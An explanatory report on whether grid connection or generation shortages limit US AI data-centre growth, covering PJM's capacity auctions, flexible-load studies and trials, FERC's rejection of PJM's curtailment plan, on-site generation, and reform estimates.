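PJM's market monitor, an independent firm that oversees its markets, wants data centres taken out of the auction forecast altogether. It attributes to data centres nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions (Howland (2026), *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone the regular auction planned for December 2026 until it had made that change (Howland (2026), *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that going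 ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions unnecessarily.

Removing data centres from the forecast would protect other customers from paying for demand that may never arrive, but it would not reduce the electricity that completed data centres use. Unless those data centres brought their own supply or agreed to wait, PJM would have bought less capacity to meet the same peak.

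### Do the price cap or PJM's model create the shortage?

A price cap can cause a shortage by discouraging suppliers. To test this, PJM reran the July auction with the same offers but without the cap. The price rose to about $555 per MW-day across most of the region, and the total bill rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM obtained only 77 MW more. Even if it had accepted every offer, it would still have been about 5,550 MW short.

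The cap therefore explains little of the 2028 shortfall among plants that were ready to bid. The rerun can't show how many others would have bid if developers had expected higher prices, and PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment. PJM also normally holds the auction more than three years before the delivery year, but the July auction came only 23 months before, which left too little time to build most new plants at any price.

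Boswall and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that much of the shortage comes from the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They spent six months reconstructing the model and conclude that it undercounts reliable output from existing plants by 3.8 GW, equal to 56% of the July shortfall. They say PJM gives too little credit for the extra power that gas turbines produce in cold, dense air, and for the protection against freezing that owners have added to their plants since Storm Elliott, the winter storm that caused many failures in December 2022.

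The physical argument is plausible, but higher ratings don't necessarily narrow the gap by the same number of megawatts. PJM's reserve target is the percentage by which rated capacity should exceed peak demand. PJM converts the total it needs into accredited capacity using the average rating of its plants, so a higher average raises the requirement. Before the July auction, an increase in that average added about 2,300 MW to the requirement, while higher forecast demand added about 1,300 MW. A better model might also justify a lower reserve target, which would reduce the requirement.

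Even if the full 3.8 GW counted, about 3 GW of the July shortfall would remain. But if Jefferies is also right about demand, PJM would have a small surplus for 2028/29. Neither correction would come close to covering the growth PJM expects by 2036.

### Did the generator queue cause it?

During PJM's consultation on the backstop, one participant called the shortfall "primarily an interconnection failure", pointing to the gigawatts of projects still in the queue (PJM's *Stakeholder feedback on reliability backstop procurement* (2026)). SemiAnalysis also lists slow connections among the causes, along with contracts that last only one year and start too soon after the auction. If PJM had connected more plants in the early 2020s, it would almost certainly have more capacity today.

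However, PJM said in 2025 that about 46 GW of projects had completed its connection studies but had not been built. It blamed problems with finance, permits, local opposition and equipment supply. Faster studies would not help these developers, though higher or more predictable payments might.

Those 46 GW would also add less than 46 GW of dependable supply, because much of the capacity is solar. If it were all solar, PJM would accredit it at 13%, or about 6 GW, slightly less than the July shortfall. Batteries and gas plants receive more credit per megawatt, so the mix of projects in the queue matters as much as how fast PJM processes them.

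Faster connection under ERCOT's connect-and-manage approach helped Texas lead the country in building new power plants, most of them solar. In January 2025, ERCOT's generator queue held 153 GW of solar and 165 GW of storage but only 28 GW of gas, according to CSIS. Yet ERCOT forecasts too little power to meet demand in summer 2028. That forecast may include data centres that never open, and batteries can cover short peaks, particularly after a sunny day. But if even half of the 200 GW of large-load requests were real, ERCOT would have to more than double the supply it can count on at peak, however quickly it connected each plant.

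## Can data centres get round both limits, and what follows for AI computing?

Grids need enough lines and plants for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), found that average demand in 22 of the largest US grid areas is only about 53% of the peak. A data centre that uses less grid power when demand peaks, known as a flexible load, may therefore not need a new line or plant. It can slow its computing, move the work elsewhere, or switch to its own batteries and generators.

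### How much flexible load could the grid take?

The Duke team took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in areas that account for 95% of the country's peak demand. They added a constant new load to every hour and assumed that total demand must never exceed the highest summer or winter peak of those years. If the peak is 100 GW and existing demand in a given hour is 95 GW, a new 10 GW load must cut its use by 5 GW for that hour. The curtailment rate is the total electricity cut over a year, divided by what the new load would use at full power all year. For each area, the team searched for the largest load that would keep the curtailment rate within a chosen limit.

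| Curtailment rate | New load the grid could take (GW) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

At the lowest rate, the new load loses the equivalent of 22 hours at full power, spread over 85 hours because most cuts are partial. PJM could add the most new load of any area, 18 GW at a 0.5% rate.

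The study leaves out transmission. Norris and colleagues warn that a flexible load could overload a local line even if regional demand stays below its peak, so utilities could not necessarily connect the table's 76 GW without upgrading the network. The figure is mainly an estimate of spare generation. It is cautious in one respect, because operators plan for reserves above the highest peak they have seen. However, PJM's reserves have since fallen short of its target, and each inflexible campus opened since 2024 has used some of the spare capacity.

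The estimate may also be too generous for spring and autumn. It applies the summer limit to April, May, September and October, when owners take plants and lines out of service for maintenance. PJM had to use emergency procedures on 12–14 October 2026, when temperatures ran up to 20 degrees above normal. PJM's Christopher Pilong told FERC that data centre demand "really is like a rising sea level", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). Flexible campuses might have to cut their power use in mild months as well as at the summer and winter peaks.

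### Can a working data centre cut its power?

Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose, tested it in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia GPUs in a commercial Oracle data centre in Phoenix. Two local utilities asked for a 25% cut in power use lasting three hours, with a 15-minute ramp at each end. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software met the target on both days by limiting the chips' power, pausing jobs and giving some jobs fewer chips. Jobs were grouped by how much slowdown their users would accept, from none to 50%, and every job stayed within its limit.

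A later London trial was harder because the software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. The cluster had 96 newer GPUs and drew 130 kW. Over five days it met all of the more than 200 power targets it received, including cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours. In a simulated emergency, it cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*).

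These results make flexible computing credible at small scale, but a one-gigawatt campus draws more than 7,000 times as much power as the London cluster. Emerald's staff wrote much of both papers, and the trials relied heavily on training and batch jobs that can wait. The Phoenix team did not adjust real-time services. Moving those services elsewhere is one way to make them flexible. In another test, Emerald shifted 10% of live traffic from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak. That can relieve a congested line in Virginia, but much of northern Illinois is also in PJM, so it may do little for a power shortage across PJM.

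Both trials also fall short of the deepest cuts in the Duke estimate. Colangelo and colleagues write that cutting use by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of new load. But in Duke's own figures, adding 98 GW requires the new load to drop by more than a quarter in 71 of its 177 curtailed hours, and by more than half in 22 of them. Cuts this deep have not been demonstrated with software alone, so many campuses would also need batteries or generators.

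Data centres already own many backup generators. On 22 July 2026, about 3,900 MW of large loads in PJM switched to backup power without being asked to, after routine disturbances on the transmission system. The sudden drop in demand caused worrying voltage swings. PJM now wants rules that keep data centres connected through small disturbances. A grid operator can count on a campus as flexible only if the operator controls when the campus disconnects and reconnects.

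Google has found that it is often faster and cheaper to pay other customers to shift their electricity use. In June 2026 it agreed to fund a 100 MW virtual power plant in PJM (Lutz (2026), *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*). A virtual power plant is a group of customers or small devices that adjust their electricity use together. Google is also still pursuing flexibility at data centres, and in September it launched a coalition for this with Nvidia and Emerald AI (Harder (2026), *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*).

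### Why FERC rejected PJM's plan

In August 2026 PJM proposed to make flexibility a condition for some new customers. A load of 50 MW or more that started service after 1 June 2027 could connect without bringing its own supply, but if reserves ran low, PJM could have the customer's utility cut any of its demand that new capacity didn't cover. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that PJM would take this step before calling on existing customers who are paid to cut their use in emergencies. PJM expected to use it only in real emergencies and would have paid for the reductions.

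A data centre could avoid the obligation by bringing new capacity, which its owner would generally have to offer into PJM's auctions for ten consecutive years. From the 2029/30 auction, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for new large loads that lacked their own. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presents this as a way to protect households from power cuts and higher bills.

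The plan addressed only the shortage of generation. A campus could have opened before the region had enough power plants, because its promise to cut its electricity use would have made up for the missing capacity. It would still have had to wait for any substation or local line it needed.

FERC rejected most of it on 9 October. Howland reported that the commission said the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investor's commentary, quotes FERC's objection that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". FERC kept only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads. The title of Gayed's article overstates the ruling, because FERC objected to who would curtail customers and did not find that curtailment can't work.

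The decision leaves the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). PJM covers 13 states, so a uniform rule will be hard to get. Texas, whose main grid lies within the state, passed a law in 2025 that requires new loads of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their use in an emergency. Voluntary agreements are another route. Some of the plans that grid operators filed in November focus on flexible loads and on customers that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

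### Building the power plant on site

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different route in Memphis, Tennessee. It opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 in a former appliance factory, months after choosing the site, and used gas turbines on trailers because the local grid could not yet supply all the power it wanted. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, had counted 35 turbines there, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. The turbines had no air permits. xAI maintained that temporary units didn't need them, while residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

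On-site gas generation avoids the wait for a grid connection, but not the shortage of equipment. A campus that orders large turbines joins the same manufacturers' waiting lists as the utilities. Smaller turbines and engines may arrive sooner, though they usually burn more fuel for each unit of electricity. The site also needs a gas pipeline, and PJM's latest strategy lists siting and permitting delays for gas infrastructure among the obstacles to new plants. A campus with no grid connection must also have spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

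Developers accept these costs because electricity is a small part of what they spend. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $0.9 billion at $100 each. The site in Abilene, Texas, for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank, costs over $40 billion for 1.2 GW, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $6.7 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the annual total from $7.6 billion to $8.5 billion, or about 12%. A developer who expects to earn back the investment should be willing to pay that to open a year earlier.

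The same calculation supports flexibility. Giving up 0.25% of a year's computing would waste about $17 million of that $6.7 billion. At the 5% rate, the loss would be about $330 million, still small compared with the loss from a year's delay. The lost computing may matter more to a customer with an urgent deadline, which is one reason the trials protected some jobs completely.

Buyers can also pay for new supply elsewhere on the grid. In October 2026 Google signed a 20-year contract for 890 MW of extra output from 11 Constellation reactors. Gayed reports that the first increase in output is due by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032, and that Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion. That is roughly $4,800 per kilowatt, almost twice SemiAnalysis's estimate for new gas plants. Another part of the deal, for 2,700 MW from existing reactors, adds nothing to the region's supply. The federal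 government is pressing for more deals that add supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them.

### Could reform free enough power by 2030?

*What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), by the non-profit research institute RAND, estimates that a combination of reforms could free 92 to 297 GW by 2030.

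| Type of reform | Examples | Estimated gain (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting | Federal land planning, broader environmental reviews | 16–54 |
| Interconnection | Adding plants at sites with spare connection capacity | 65–130 |
| Existing transmission | Sensors and controls that let lines carry more | 0–7 or more |
| Backup and on-site generation | Cleaner backup generators, incentives to use them in emergencies | 11–106 |

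Interconnection offers the largest gain, but much of it would come from connecting new plants faster at existing sites, which would relieve a shortage of generation. The gain is therefore weaker evidence for blaming the grid than it may seem. The four types do not include building new lines.

RAND started with 66 barriers and kept the 17 that policymakers could probably address by 2030 and in which the federal government has a meaningful role. The ranking therefore measures what reform could change, and it excludes barriers outside federal control, however serious. The totals are also sums of the four rows, although RAND says the reforms depend on one another. Faster permits, for example, help little if the plants then wait in a queue, so the low end of the totals is a safer guide than the high end.

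Even 92 GW looks ample next to forecasts of AI demand alone, but AI will have to share any new capacity with factories, electric heating and other data centres. In August 2025 EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that American AI used about 5 GW and could need more than 50 GW by 2030. Anthropic expected demand to reach that level by 2028. PJM alone expects its total peak demand to rise by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with roughly 30 GW of that coming from data centres.

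National totals also don't show where spare capacity is, which matters for large training runs. EPRI and Epoch projected that the largest training run in 2030 could draw 4 to 16 GW. Such a run could use spare capacity scattered across 22 grid areas only if its developer could split the work between sites or build lines to bring the power to one place.

Epoch's researchers have been sceptical that power will stop AI's growth. In a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, they argued that AI companies can afford expensive electricity and have several ways to get it, including gas, solar and flexible demand. The cost calculation above supports the claim that companies can afford the electricity, but whether they can get it depends on how quickly suppliers can deliver equipment.

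Chip sales do not yet show a sharp power limit. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but still very fast. Sales are an imperfect test because a company can buy chips and leave them in a warehouse, as Nadella said Microsoft risked doing. But buyers are unlikely to keep doubling their orders if they expect most of the chips to sit unused.

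Power demand grows more slowly than computing because newer chips do more work per watt. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, close to the trend Epoch has measured, 2.5 times as much computing a year later needs about 1.8 times as much power. At that rate, the power needed for each quarter's new chips would double about every 14 months.

### What each limit would do to AI's growth

If grid connection is the binding constraint, growth comes later and in different places. If every new campus opened a year late, the amount of computing in use would stay a year behind where it could have been, but it could still grow at the same rate. Developers would also move to regions with spare transmission capacity or build their own power plants, as xAI did. Finished models can be run elsewhere fairly easily, but a giant training site has fewer alternatives.

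A shortage of generation is harder to escape by moving within a region. Once flexible demand has used the hours when the grid has spare generating capacity, total load can grow only as fast as new accredited capacity arrives. Utilities then have to turn data centres away or let households and other customers share higher prices and a greater risk of power cuts. On-site plants add supply, but if they use turbines that a utility would otherwise have bought, the country gains less capacity than the campus does.

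A company that can afford $40 billion for a site can also pay for turbines, batteries or a nuclear contract. Smaller developers depend more on ordinary grid connections, so a long shortage could concentrate AI computing among fewer companies even if total capacity kept growing.

### China has the power but not the chips

China adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States and can build long transmission lines much faster. But its AI companies have trouble getting the most advanced AI chips, because the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In an Epoch AI dataset from May 2025, China had about 15% of the computing power in known GPU clusters and the United States had about 75%, though the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's clusters.

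Cheap electricity can make up for some of this. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. To produce the same output, those chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a model designed for the Chinese market. A subsidy can cover the higher bill, but it can't fix a chip shortage caused by limited factory capacity. If American companies solved their power problem, they would face a milder shortage, and their growth would depend on how many processors and how much memory manufacturers could deliver.

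### Local opposition

Money and federal reform have less effect on neighbours who don't want a project. In January 2026 the news site Heatmap reported that developers had cancelled at least 25 data centre projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together the projects would have drawn at least 4.7 GW, roughly half the average yearly growth in the EPRI and Epoch forecast, although not all of them were for AI. Some might have failed anyway, and some developers will have moved to other towns.

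Residents object to noise, water use, lost farmland and higher electricity bills, and many of these complaints also apply to the equipment that would relieve the power shortage. In Maryland, landowners have fought the Piedmont Reliability Project, a 67-mile high-voltage line that PJM approved partly to serve growing data centre demand, and some refused to let surveyors onto their property. In Memphis, the dispute was over the turbines. A developer who gives up on a contested line and builds a gas plant on site may only be replacing the line's opponents with people who live next to the data centre.
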